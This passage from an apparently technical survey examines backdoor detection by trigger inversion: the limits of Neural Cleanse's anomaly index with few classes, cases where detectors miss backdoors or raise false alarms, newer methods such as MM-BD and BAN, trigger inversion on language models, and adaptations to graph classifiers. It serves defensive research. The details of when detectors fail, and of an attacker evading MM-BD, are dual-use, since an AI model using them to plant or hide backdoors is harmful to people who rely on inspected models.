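For a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, a smallest probability of 0.01 becomes 0.35 after correcting for the number of classes, which is not evidence of a backdoor. Simple scores based on the median absolute deviation are still used, for instance in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which tests a backdoor attack on image encoders.

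### The same small trigger with different clean classes

The anomaly index depends on the clean classes as much as on the target class. Here are two models, each with seven classes, a smallest norm of 20 and a median of 55.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | 20, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63 | 20, 25, 38, 55, 70, 82, 95 |
| Distances from the median, in order | 0, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 35 | 0, 15, 17, 27, 30, 35, 40 |
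| Median absolute deviation | 5 | 27 |
| Index of the smallest norm | 4.72 | 0.87 |

In both models, the smallest norm is 35 below the median. In model A, the other six norms are close together, so the test flags the class with a norm of 20. In model B, the norms are so spread out that 35 is less than one estimated standard deviation, so the test doesn't flag any class.

Suppose the class with a norm of 20 is the target of a backdoor in both models. In model A, the test would still catch a trigger up to about twice as large, because it flags any smallest norm below about 40. In model B, the test would miss even a trigger of size zero, because replacing 20 with 0 leaves the median absolute deviation at 27 and raises the index only to 1.37.

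This follows from a general limit. A norm can't be less than zero, so no class can be further below the median than $M$, and the index of a small norm is at most

$$\frac{M}{1.4826\,S}.$$

The limit is above 2 only if the median absolute deviation is less than about 34% of the median. It was 14% in the traffic-sign example at the start of this section, so an index of up to 4.9 was possible, and it is 49% in model B. An inspector can check this before drawing any conclusion from a model that passes. If the median absolute deviation is more than 34% of the median, the model would have passed with any backdoor, as long as the clean classes kept the same spread. Classes of nodes may well differ this much naturally.

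### Two classes

With two classes, the index can't detect anything. If the norms are $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$, the median is halfway between them. Both norms are then $(b-a)/2$ from the median, so the median absolute deviation is $(b-a)/2$ as well, and each class has an index of

$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826\,(b-a)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.674.$$

Qiu and colleagues give this proof and conclude that Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model, even one with a backdoor. The four-pixel classifier from the previous section had norms of about 0.50 and 1.33, but both classes have an index of 0.674. The index would still be 0.674 if the norms were 0.01 and 1,000. Detectors for two-class models need some other standard of comparison.

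### Three classes

With three classes, the test can flag a class, but the result depends on just two gaps. Let the norms be $a < b < c$. The median is $b$, and the distances from it are $b-a$, 0 and $c-b$. The median of these three distances is the smaller of the two gaps, so the index of the smallest norm is

$$\frac{b-a}{1.4826\,\min(b-a,\; c-b)}.$$

If the lower gap is the smaller one, the index is 0.674 again. Otherwise it is the ratio of the lower gap to the upper gap, divided by 1.4826. The test therefore flags the smallest class only if the lower gap is more than 2.97 times the upper gap.

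This rule can give strange results. Norms of 2, 40 and 60 have gaps of 38 and 20, and an index of 1.28. The test passes the model, although one class needs only a twentieth of the change that the next one needs. Norms of 30, 40 and 42 have gaps of 10 and 2, and an index of 3.37. The test flags the class with a norm of 30 because the two larger norms happen to be close together, although 30 is only a quarter below 40.

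To see how often that happens by chance, suppose the model has no backdoor and its three norms are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. Whatever the smallest and largest norms are, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between them. The lower gap is more than 2.97 times the upper gap if the middle norm falls in the top $1/(1+2.97)$ of that interval, so 25% of clean models would fail the test.

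The exact rate depends on how the norms are distributed. It works out to 23% if they are normally distributed and 14% if they follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Real norms won't follow any of these distributions exactly, but under all three the test flags far more than 5% of clean models.

The test can also miss backdoors, which is just as much of a problem. Even if the backdoor's trigger has a norm of almost zero, detection depends on how similar the two clean classes are, because the test flags the trigger only if the larger clean norm is less than 1.34 times the smaller one.

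### Four to seven classes

The false-alarm rate falls slowly as the number of classes grows, so a few more classes do not solve the problem. The table extends the calculation for clean models with independent, evenly distributed norms. Its last column gives the threshold that would reduce false alarms to 5%. Three rows correspond to the citation graphs PubMed, CiteSeer and Cora.

| Classes | Dataset of this size | Clean models flagged at a threshold of 2 | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
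|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PubMed | 25% | 12.8 |
| 4 | | 20% | 5.0 |
| 5 | | 25% | 5.8 |
| 6 | CiteSeer | 21% | 4.1 |
| 7 | Cora | 23% | 4.2 |
| 10 | MNIST | 18% | 3.1 |

The rate goes up and down because, with an odd number of classes, the median is one of the norms. Its distance from the median is zero, which lowers the median absolute deviation and raises the index. With very many classes, evenly distributed norms would cause almost no false alarms, because the smallest possible norm would have an index of only about 1.35. So the high rates for small numbers of classes come from estimating the spread from a handful of values, not from a long lower tail. In a seven-class model, the median absolute deviation is the distance from the median to the third-closest of the other classes' norms.

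Raising the threshold works reasonably well for seven classes. Model A has an index of 4.72, so the test would still flag it at a threshold of 4.2. But a higher threshold requires the clean classes to have more similar norms. At 4.2, the test would miss even a trigger of size zero unless the median absolute deviation were below 16% of the median, instead of 34%. For three classes, this requirement is too strict to be practical. At a threshold of 12.8, the lower gap has to be at least 19 times the upper gap, so the test could find a trigger of almost no size only if the two clean norms were within about 5% of each other.

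Wang and colleagues ran no experiments with fewer than ten classes, so their results don't directly support a threshold of 2 on any of the three citation graphs. On Cora or CiteSeer, an index slightly above 2 is weak evidence of a backdoor, since more than a fifth of clean models could reach it by chance. On PubMed, the inspector learns little from either a flag or a pass.

Searching for a separate change for each ordered pair of classes would give the inspector more values to compare, though values that share a class are unlikely to be independent. A seven-class model has 42 such pairs, and leaving out the six that lead to the candidate class leaves 36, which may be enough to fit a distribution. A three-class model has six pairs, and only four remain after the same exclusion.

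## Where does the test fail on images, and what has been done about it?

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor if the trigger is large, if many classes have backdoors, or if the trigger works only on some classes of input. Wang and colleagues tested all three cases in their original paper. Later researchers found that the search for a trigger often goes wrong, even on the simple backdoors it was designed for, and that clean models can also have small triggers. Some of these researchers improved the search, and others stopped comparing trigger sizes.

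### Large triggers

On the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image, and the reversed trigger for the target class grew with it. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the target class's norm no longer stood out from those of the clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The test still caught the backdoor in all four models they tried when they made the pattern more complicated by giving each pixel of a small square a random colour.

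The largest trigger the test can catch depends on how much an image must change for the model to misclassify it into a clean class. The limit was 39% of the image for the YouTube Face model and 18% for the handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, 1,283 against ten, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign model has 43 classes and a limit close to that of the digits. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found that on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%.

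Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, and by then its visibility may not matter much. How much it matters depends on whether anyone looks at the inputs. A guard at a gate would notice a visitor with a pattern over a third of their face, but nobody looks at most of the pictures that an automated filter classifies.

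Some triggers have no mask whose size the test could measure. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram photo filters as triggers, with a success rate of 99%. A filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

### Many infected classes

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in one model. When Wang and colleagues gave more than eight of the traffic-sign model's 43 classes a trigger each, the outlier test could hardly pick out those classes. The limit was three of ten classes for the digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

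Eight of 43 is only 19%, while the median and the median absolute deviation stay finite even when almost half of the values are extreme. The test fails well before that point because the infected classes pull the median down and widen the estimated spread. Suppose the clean norms are normally distributed and every infected class lies three standard deviations below their centre. A single infected class among 43 then has an index of about 2.9. With eight infected classes, each has an index of about 2.0, and with nine, about 1.9. The match with the experiment is probably partly luck, since real norms won't all lie at the same distance.

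The search itself still recovered the right trigger for every infected class, and these triggers all had smaller norms than those found for clean classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious inspector look at the reversed triggers by eye or retrain the model on all of them. When all 43 classes had backdoors, this retraining cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

If one class has several triggers, the search finds them one at a time. Wang and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model with nine triggers for the same target class, each a white square in a different position. A single run found and removed only one, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

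### Backdoors that work on only some classes

A trigger might make a classifier label stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that moves images of every class into "speed limit". This trigger doesn't do that, so its size no longer limits how large the smallest such change can be.

Wang and colleagues address this by running a separate search for each ordered pair of classes, using only images of the first class, and then looking for an outlier among the pairs. This method found the backdoor in a digit model that had one for a single pair. But ten classes need 90 searches instead of ten, and 43 classes need 1,806 instead of 43. If each search took as long as those that Yu and colleagues timed on a 43-class model, the 1,806 searches would take about two days. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could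 reduce the extra computation from a factor of $N$ to a factor of $\log N$, but they left the evaluation to future work.

The computation required has also limited research. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a different group, compared several detectors, including one that searches over pairs of classes. It ran the full pairwise search only on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, it ran one search per target class, because repeated experiments would otherwise have been infeasible.

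Their results also suggest that Neural Cleanse detects such backdoors more often than one would expect. On CIFAR-10, it detected 93.3% of backdoors when the attacker had trained a small patch to work on a single class, and 96.7% when the same kind of patch worked on all the others. With a patch of one colour, it detected 90.0% of the single-class backdoors and 76.7% of those that worked on all the other classes. A detection counted only if the test also identified the right target class, so false alarms can't explain much of this. Perhaps a model that learns to respond to a patch on one class of image often responds to it on others too. With a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, the test detected only 66.7% of the single-class backdoors, against 100% of the others.

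*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector for visible triggers based on the largest fraction of images that a pattern can make the model misclassify, rather than on how small the pattern can be. The method requires no assumption about how many classes the backdoor affects, and it is meant to identify those classes as well as the target class.

### Searches that miss the trigger

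The search can fail even when a small trigger exists. Tao and colleagues plotted how the quantity that Neural Cleanse minimises varies around the best solution. The surface had several separate dips, and a search that enters one stays there. The surface for their own method was a smooth valley sloping down to the best solution.

Tao and colleagues replace the mask with two variables for each pixel, one for increases in its value and one for decreases. A tanh function converts each variable to a change between zero and the maximum. The function is almost flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at "no change" and still change later if the search needs it. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse's triggers altered more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on an average of 42% of new images. Tao and colleagues' triggers altered between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on an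 average of 62%.

The gain in detection was smaller than the gain in trigger quality. Tao and colleagues added their search to K-arm, a scanner built on Neural Cleanse, and tested it on 300 models from the TrojAI competition. Accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%. This may be because a better search also finds smaller triggers for the clean classes, and the test uses only the gap between classes as evidence.

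The new search made more difference on WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave the four published WaNet models indices between 1.03 and 1.74, missing all of them. The new search raised the indices to between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines, which a much smaller change can produce. So a trigger that covers the whole image can still leave a small shortcut. Only four models were tested, though, and the index of 2.25 came from a ten-class model, where a clean model might well exceed 2 by chance.

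Liu and colleagues showed that the search can also find the wrong pattern, depending on its random starting point. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 model so that a yellow rectangle made it classify any image as "airplane". Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a pattern that looked like a wing in the other 40%. The wing pattern also makes the model answer "airplane", but it is not unusually small, so the test may not flag the class. The search also needs enough images. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, the detection rate was about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten, one for each class.

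Their own method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), examines the network's neurons before it searches for a trigger. It sets the activation of one neuron at a time to a range of values and records how the outputs change. A neuron is suspicious if raising its activation strongly favours one class whatever the input image. Ordinary neurons can also do this if they represent a distinctive feature, such as a wing. ABS therefore searches for an input trigger that activates the suspicious neuron, and reports a backdoor only if the trigger consistently makes the network assign images of other classes to the favoured class.

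Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. With one image per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings. ABS relies on a single neuron being able to activate the backdoor, which was true of the attacks they studied but may not be true of others. In a later comparison by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, ABS detected 96.7% of patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 when the patch worked on all classes, but only 46.7% when it worked on one. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, it detected only two of ten.

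### Small triggers in clean models

The opposite problem arises when a clean class has a small trigger of its own. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) show a reversed trigger that Neural Cleanse found for the class "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model, although no attacker had planted it. The trigger looked like an airplane, and adding it to other pictures made the model classify them as airplanes. They connect this with universal adversarial perturbations, which are much like what Neural Cleanse searches for.

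Their remedy is to compare the model with a repaired copy of itself. The inspector first retrains the model on a small set of trusted images to remove any backdoor while changing the weights as little as possible. The search then looks for a trigger that sends images to the candidate class in the original model but leaves the repaired copy's answers correct. A planted trigger should fool only the original, whereas an airplane-shaped trigger should fool both models, so the search should not settle on it. The score for each class depends on success rates instead of a norm, and the model's score is the highest of these.

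Lukas and Kerschbaum measured detection on the same scale as Tian and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5. Their method did better than Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images they tried. It was still unreliable on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.76 against a simple patch and between 0.65 and 0.73 against five other attacks. On ImageNet it scored 0.97 against the patch, but only 0.55 against a trigger made from an adversarial perturbation. That trigger is presumably hard to detect because it resembles the natural weaknesses that the comparison is meant to cancel out. The ImageNet results rest on only a few models per setting.

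A user can also try to make natural triggers larger. Tao and colleagues retrained a house-number classifier on correctly labeled images that contained the classifier's own natural triggers. The average size of the triggers that Neural Cleanse could find rose from 55 to 123, and accuracy fell from 95.15% to 94.18%. This retraining makes the model harder to fool, whether or not an attacker caused the weakness.

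Nobody has found a general way to tell a natural shortcut from a planted one, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues call an open problem. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which summarises a US intelligence agencies' research programme, uses the term "natural Trojans" for natural shortcuts and gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An attacker can exploit natural shortcuts just like planted ones.

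### The maximum margin

Several newer tests drop the comparison of trigger sizes. MM-BD, the method that Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose, looks instead at how confident the model can become. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a score $g_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The margin of a class is the amount by which its score exceeds the highest score of any other class. For each class, MM-BD searches over all possible inputs $x$ for the largest margin:

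$$r_c = \max_x \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} g_k(x) \Big].$$

The search runs 30 times for each class, starting from random noise each time, and keeps the best result. The input doesn't have to resemble a real image, so the inspector needs no clean images.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows why a backdoor affects this number. Its margin for class $t$ is the score $s = -5 + 3(p_1+p_2+p_3) + 10\,p_4$, which reaches 14 when all four pixels are white. The margin for the other class is $-s$, which reaches 5 when they are all black. Without the backdoor's weight on the fourth pixel, the largest margin for $t$ would be 4.

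Wang, Xiang and colleagues give a more general argument for a linear model, where the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. Suppose training makes the model classify every training image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$. Take an image $x$ of class $s$ and a trigger $v$ that the attacker adds to it. The clean image must favour $s$ over $t$ by at least $\tau$, and the image with the trigger must favour $t$ over $s$ by at least $\tau$. The trigger has to overcome the first margin and supply the second, so

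$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \ge 2\tau.$$

Ordinary images are only guaranteed a margin of $\tau$. This explains why a backdoor tends to produce large margins, but it doesn't prove that the target class will stand out, because both figures are minimums and a clean class may have a margin far above its own. For real networks, the claim that the target class stands out rests on experiments. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while birds, for example, vary in species and pose, so the network learns the trigger too well.

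MM-BD then uses the kind of test described earlier for changes between pairs of classes. It fits a skewed distribution to all the margins except the largest, corrects for the number of classes, and flags the model if the probability $p$ that a model without a backdoor would have so large a margin is below 0.05.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 models and 30 for each kind of backdoor. The table shows some of their results for backdoors that work on all classes.

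| Method | Clean images per class | Clean models passed | Small patch detected | One-pixel change detected | Blended patch detected | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 56.7% | 96.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 308 |
| ABS | 1 | 93.3% | 96.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50 |
| MM-BD | 0 | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27 |

Neural Cleanse does well on patch triggers, the kind it was designed to detect, but it flags more than four in ten clean models, even with the detection threshold that suited it best. The test used ten images per class, which is a realistic number for someone who has downloaded a model. Neural Cleanse might have done better with more images, since the original paper used the whole training set.

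MM-BD also raises more false alarms than its threshold implies. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, the false-alarm rate was 11.3% instead of the expected 5%, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute to fitting a distribution to only nine values. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced detection from 91.3% to 82.3%. On TinyImageNet, MM-BD correctly judged all ten clean models to be clean, while Neural Cleanse did so for three.

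MM-BD has other weaknesses. A clean model can fail the test if its training data contain far more images of one class than of the others. If every class has a backdoor, there are no clean margins for comparison. An attacker who controls the training and knows about the test can also evade it. One such model had an attack success rate of 96%, an accuracy of 88.75% and a $p$ of 0.34. MM-BD also still judges each class against the rest, so for a three-class model it would have to estimate a distribution from two values.

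### Noise in the weights and changes inside the network

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, disturb the network's weights instead of its inputs. For a network with weights $w$ and biases $b$, the method looks for small relative changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ that make the model do as badly as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\; \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\,w,\; (1+\xi)\,b\big),$$

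where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average cross-entropy on the correct labels and a fixed limit applies to the size of the changes. In a clean model, the resulting mistakes are spread over the classes. In a backdoored model, many of them fall in the target class, because disturbing the neurons that carry the backdoor is an easy way to cause mistakes.

The outcome varied a lot between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a step. They fit a mask to the features in the network's last hidden layer to separate those the model needs for correct answers from the rest, where a backdoor would be. They then run clean images through the disturbed network using only the remaining features. BAN reports a backdoor if a large share of the predictions falls in one class.

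BAN's average detection rate was 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF, the best earlier method of this type. BAN was also 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF can miss BadNets, the simple patch attack from 2017. BTI-DBF doesn't penalize the size of its mask, so the mask can grow to include every feature, leaving none in which to look for a backdoor. Adding a penalty solved this, but the failure suggests that methods designed for elaborate triggers still need testing on older ones.

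Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, look for a shared change inside the network. Their search finds a separate small change for each image, but favours changes that all shift the features in some hidden layer by the same amount. If $\mu$ is the average shift and $\sigma$ measures how much the individual shifts vary around it, the statistic is

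$$\frac{\sigma}{\lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

A backdoor should make this ratio unusually small, because the network has learned one large internal response to the trigger. There is no reason to expect ordinary adversarial changes to resemble one another. Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a patch, a faint chessboard, a warped image and a blended picture, using ten clean images per class, and reported a distinctive signal across these attacks. The idea is relevant wherever the trigger differs from input to input, as with adaptive triggers on graphs. But the method still has to identify which class's ratio is unusual, using either the median absolute deviation or a fitted distribution.

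### Two-class models

None of this helps if the inspector can only compare two classes, since the anomaly index is then always 0.674. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a statistic called expected transferability, which tests each class separately. For two random images from the same class, it is the probability that the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the first also makes it misclassify the second.

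In a backdoored model, the smallest change for one image is likely to be close to the trigger, which also works on other images. In a clean model, the change is more likely to exploit something particular to that image. Xiang and colleagues use a threshold of one half for every dataset, attack and search method, so the inspector doesn't need clean classes or clean models to learn what is normal. For the same reason, the test also works when many classes have backdoors, a case in which Neural Cleanse's outlier test fails.

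A fixed threshold removes the need to assume that most classes are clean, but it requires an assumption about how changes transfer between images in any clean model. A natural shortcut, such as the airplane-shaped trigger, would still count as evidence that a clean class has a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion in 2026

The detection rates above are mostly dated. The experiments with Neural Cleanse and ABS date from 2019, those of Tao and colleagues and MM-BD from 2022, and BAN's from 2024, nearly all on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Trigger inversion is still in use, however. The TrojAI report of January 2026 compares it with the other main approach, weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. Weight analysis is faster and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models. Trigger inversion takes much more computation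 but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

According to the report, however, a technique that works on images often fails on text, and the research teams had to do a lot of work to adapt one to a new kind of data. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model also remains an unsolved problem.

Recent methods keep Neural Cleanse's overall procedure but change some of its steps. Jindal and colleagues, who inspect CLIP models, still search for a trigger for each class and then look for an outlier. Their search allows only faint changes and is designed to maximize the margin between the candidate class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to show any of the model's classes, so an inspector can use it without any of the customer's data.

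For large language models, the TrojAI report calls the older detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. *CSO-LLM* (June 2026) suggests that this is too sweeping, at least for triggers that are fixed phrases. It reports trigger inversion on language models trained to classify text, including versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Several older search methods recovered a trigger of one token (a word or part of a word) in some settings but not in others. The new method was by far the best, especially for a trigger of three tokens. The models were small and the triggers short, so the results provide little evidence about the conversational triggers described in the TrojAI report.

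Text is harder to search than images partly because an inspector can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, and see whether the output moves in the right direction. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect MM-BD to have the same difficulty with any categorical data, and suggest search methods that don't rely on gradients. Graphs also pose this difficulty, since an edge is either present or absent, as is a word in a paper.

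## What does "the smallest change" mean on a graph?

To run Neural Cleanse on a graph, an inspector first has to decide how to measure the size of a change. This is easy for images, where only pixels can change. In a graph, a node's features can change, edges can appear or disappear, and new nodes can join. These changes have no natural common unit. In a citation graph, for example, there is no natural way to decide how many changed words in a paper equal one new citation.

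Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) met the same problem in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, when they looked for small changes that make a node classifier fail. They point out that discrete edges and features are difficult to search over and that people can't judge a large graph by eye. An inspector can see whether a reversed trigger on a road sign is a small square or covers half the picture, but a list of altered words and citations gives no such visual impression.

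### The cost of replacing a subgraph

Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to classifiers of whole graphs, such as molecules. Their trigger is a subgraph $g_t$ that replaces a subgraph $g$ with the same number of nodes. If the trigger's nodes are $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and the nodes they replace are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the cost of the replacement is

$$\Delta(g_t, g) = \big\lVert (X_{v_1}, \dots, X_{v_n}) - (X_{u_1}, \dots, X_{u_n}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

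Each $X$ is a list of numbers that holds a node's descriptive features, such as the type of atom, and its topological features, which describe its edges. The formula joins the lists end to end and adds up the absolute differences.

This determines how much an edge counts relative to a descriptive feature, although no one chose the ratio. Suppose a node's topological features are a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each node it shares an edge with. A trigger turns a chain of three atoms into a triangle and changes one binary descriptive feature. The new edge appears in the rows of both its end nodes, so it adds 2 to the size of the change, while the feature adds 1. An edge therefore counts as much as two binary features. If the descriptive feature ran from 0 to 100, changing it could count 50 times as much as adding an edge.

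The minimum perturbation cost of class $y$ is the least total cost of moving all the graphs outside that class into it:

$$\min_{g_t} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{D}_{\bar{y}}} \; \min_{g \subset G} \Delta(g_t, g) \qquad \text{such that } f(G \ominus g \oplus g_t) = y .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\bar{y}}$ is a set of clean graphs from the other classes, $f$ is the model, and $G \ominus g \oplus g_t$ is the graph $G$ with $g$ replaced by the trigger $g_t$. The inner minimum is taken over the places in each graph where the trigger could go, and the outer minimum is taken over possible triggers.

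An image trigger has the same mask norm on every picture. A graph trigger requires a larger change in a graph that contains nothing like it, so the formula adds up the sizes of the changes over all the graphs. This total also grows with the number of graphs. An inspector whose classes differ in size should therefore compare the average change per graph, or sample equally from each class as Xi and colleagues did.

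Finding the place where a trigger needs the smallest change can take a lot of computation. Even finding an exact copy of a given subgraph is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The search is manageable for small triggers in small graphs, since a three-node trigger has only 3,360 possible placements in a molecule of 16 atoms.

### Three families of search

Xi and colleagues ran three versions of the search, which differ in how much of the trigger can vary between graphs. A fully universal search uses the same edges and features for every graph. A partly adaptive search keeps the edges fixed but chooses the features separately for each graph. A fully adaptive search chooses both separately. Each successive version removes a restriction, so the true minimum size of the change can only fall or stay the same.

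The fully universal search is the graph counterpart of Neural Cleanse. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) identifies the difficulty of constructing a universal trigger as the main limit on model inspection for graph neural networks. If the attacker used adaptive triggers, a small universal trigger may not exist, and the bound that justifies the search on images does not apply.

A fully adaptive search can find an adaptive trigger, but it no longer requires one change to work on all inputs. It finds a separate adversarial example for each graph, and such examples also exist for models without backdoors. The partly adaptive search is a compromise that requires only the trigger's shape to be the same for all inputs.

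In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recover triggers from graph classifiers differently. They fix the number of trigger nodes in advance, arguing that the exact number hardly matters because aggregation gathers the trigger's influence into one important node. They then search for a trigger that makes the model's internal representations of different graphs nearly identical. The trigger replaces the nodes that matter least to the model's prediction, so it has to outweigh the important ones that remain.

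In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on molecules, the trigger's position affected how well the models could be repaired. Triggers recovered with random placement succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, about as often as those recovered in the chosen positions. But after the recovered triggers were used to repair the models, the attackers' own triggers still worked on 15% to 31% of graphs if the recovered ones had been placed at random, compared with 2% to 7% if they had been in the chosen positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that random placement tends to find natural weaknesses of the model. Their method is meant for repair, and it can't supply the values for an anomaly index because it fixes the trigger's size, which leaves no sizes to compare.

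### A version for node classifiers

The following version for node classifiers is a construction, not a published method. It combines Neural Cleanse's objective with the kinds of trigger that attackers use on nodes. Let $S_y$ be a set of clean nodes that the model puts in classes other than $y$, and let $G \oplus_v T$ be the graph $G$ with trigger $T$ applied to node $v$ only. For each class, the inspector solves

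$$\min_{T} \;\; \frac{1}{|S_y|} \sum_{v \in S_y} \ell\big(y,\, f(v;\, G \oplus_v T)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{size}(T).$$

Here $f(v; G)$ is the model's output for node $v$ in graph $G$, and $\ell$ and $\lambda$ work as they did for images. The minimum perturbation cost of class $y$ is the smallest perturbation size that reaches a 99% success rate, and the anomaly index compares these values across classes. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes trigger-carrying nodes similarly, with a trigger attached to the part of the graph that determines one node's prediction.

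The trigger $T$ can take either of two forms. A feature trigger has a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ with one value per feature, and changes the node's features from $x_v$ to $(1-m)\,x_v + m\,p$, multiplying entry by entry. Its size is $\lVert m \rVert_1$, as with images. The other form is an attached subgraph. If the features are binary, its size is

$$\mathrm{size}(T) = \lVert F \rVert_1 + w\,e,$$

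where $F$ holds the features of the new nodes, $e$ is the number of new edges, including those that join the subgraph to $v$, and $w$ is the price of an edge in feature changes. The trigger may also link $v$ to nodes that are already in the graph, in which case only the edges add to its size.

### The price of an edge

The simplest choice is $w = 1$, which counts a changed feature and a changed edge equally. Zügner and colleagues do this, and so do Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, where the edges and features of the added nodes count toward a single limit. Equal weights are convenient but arbitrary. Zügner and colleagues doubted that limiting the count is enough to make a change unnoticeable, so they also required the altered graph to keep roughly the same distribution of edges per node and to avoid implausible combinations of features.

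Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, measure the size of a change by giving separate weights to adding and removing features and edges. On a version of Cora, they calculated how many correct predictions were guaranteed to stay the same under any change up to a given total weight. Raising the weight of added edges increased this number significantly, while raising the weight of removed edges made almost no difference. They conclude that adding edges is probably much more effective at changing predictions than removing them. The same model can therefore appear fragile or robust depending on the weight given to an added edge.

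The weight given to each kind of change can also affect which class looks most suspicious. For example, suppose a small model sorts papers into biology, physics and chemistry, and sums over neighbours instead of averaging. A paper's physics score is the number of physics words in it and its neighbours, and its chemistry score is twice the number of chemistry words in them. Every biology paper has a biology score of 6 and scores of 0 for the other two classes, so a trigger has to raise the physics or chemistry score above 6. The trigger can add words to the paper or link it to existing papers. Each physics paper contains seven physics words, and each chemistry paper contains two chemistry words.

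| Target class and method | Words added | Edges added | Cost if an edge costs 1 | Cost if an edge costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, words only | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Physics, edges only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chemistry, words only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chemistry, edges only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Chemistry, both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

If an edge counts as 1, the smallest change that leads to physics has size 1 and the smallest that leads to chemistry has size 2. If an edge counts as 10, the sizes are 7 for physics and 4 for chemistry. The order switches when an edge counts as 4, even if the model stays the same.

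An inspector might choose a weight for each type of edit according to the setting. *Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence* (2024) gives differences between settings as a reason for weighting types of edit separately. In a social network, for example, adding links from fake accounts is easy, while editing another person's profile is hard. But weights that reflect the attacker's effort won't necessarily give clean classes similar total weights, as the outlier test requires.

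Another possibility is to count edge changes and feature changes separately. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, set a separate limit for each kind of change and record the combinations at which they can no longer guarantee a prediction. For a backdoor test, this would give each class a curve showing how many edges it needs for each number of feature changes. A class whose curve lay far below all the others would be suspicious however the two kinds of change were weighted. The anomaly index needs a single number per class, however, and curves that cross have no clear order.

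The choice of $w$ doesn't matter if every class's trigger has the same shape. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) attach one new node by one edge and count only the node's features. Counting the edge too would add $w$ to every class's trigger size. The median would also rise by $w$, so the distances from it, and therefore the anomaly index, would be the same whatever the value of $w$. Using one fixed shape is probably the most sensible default for an inspector, although it could miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular arrangement of several nodes.

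### Which nodes have to change class

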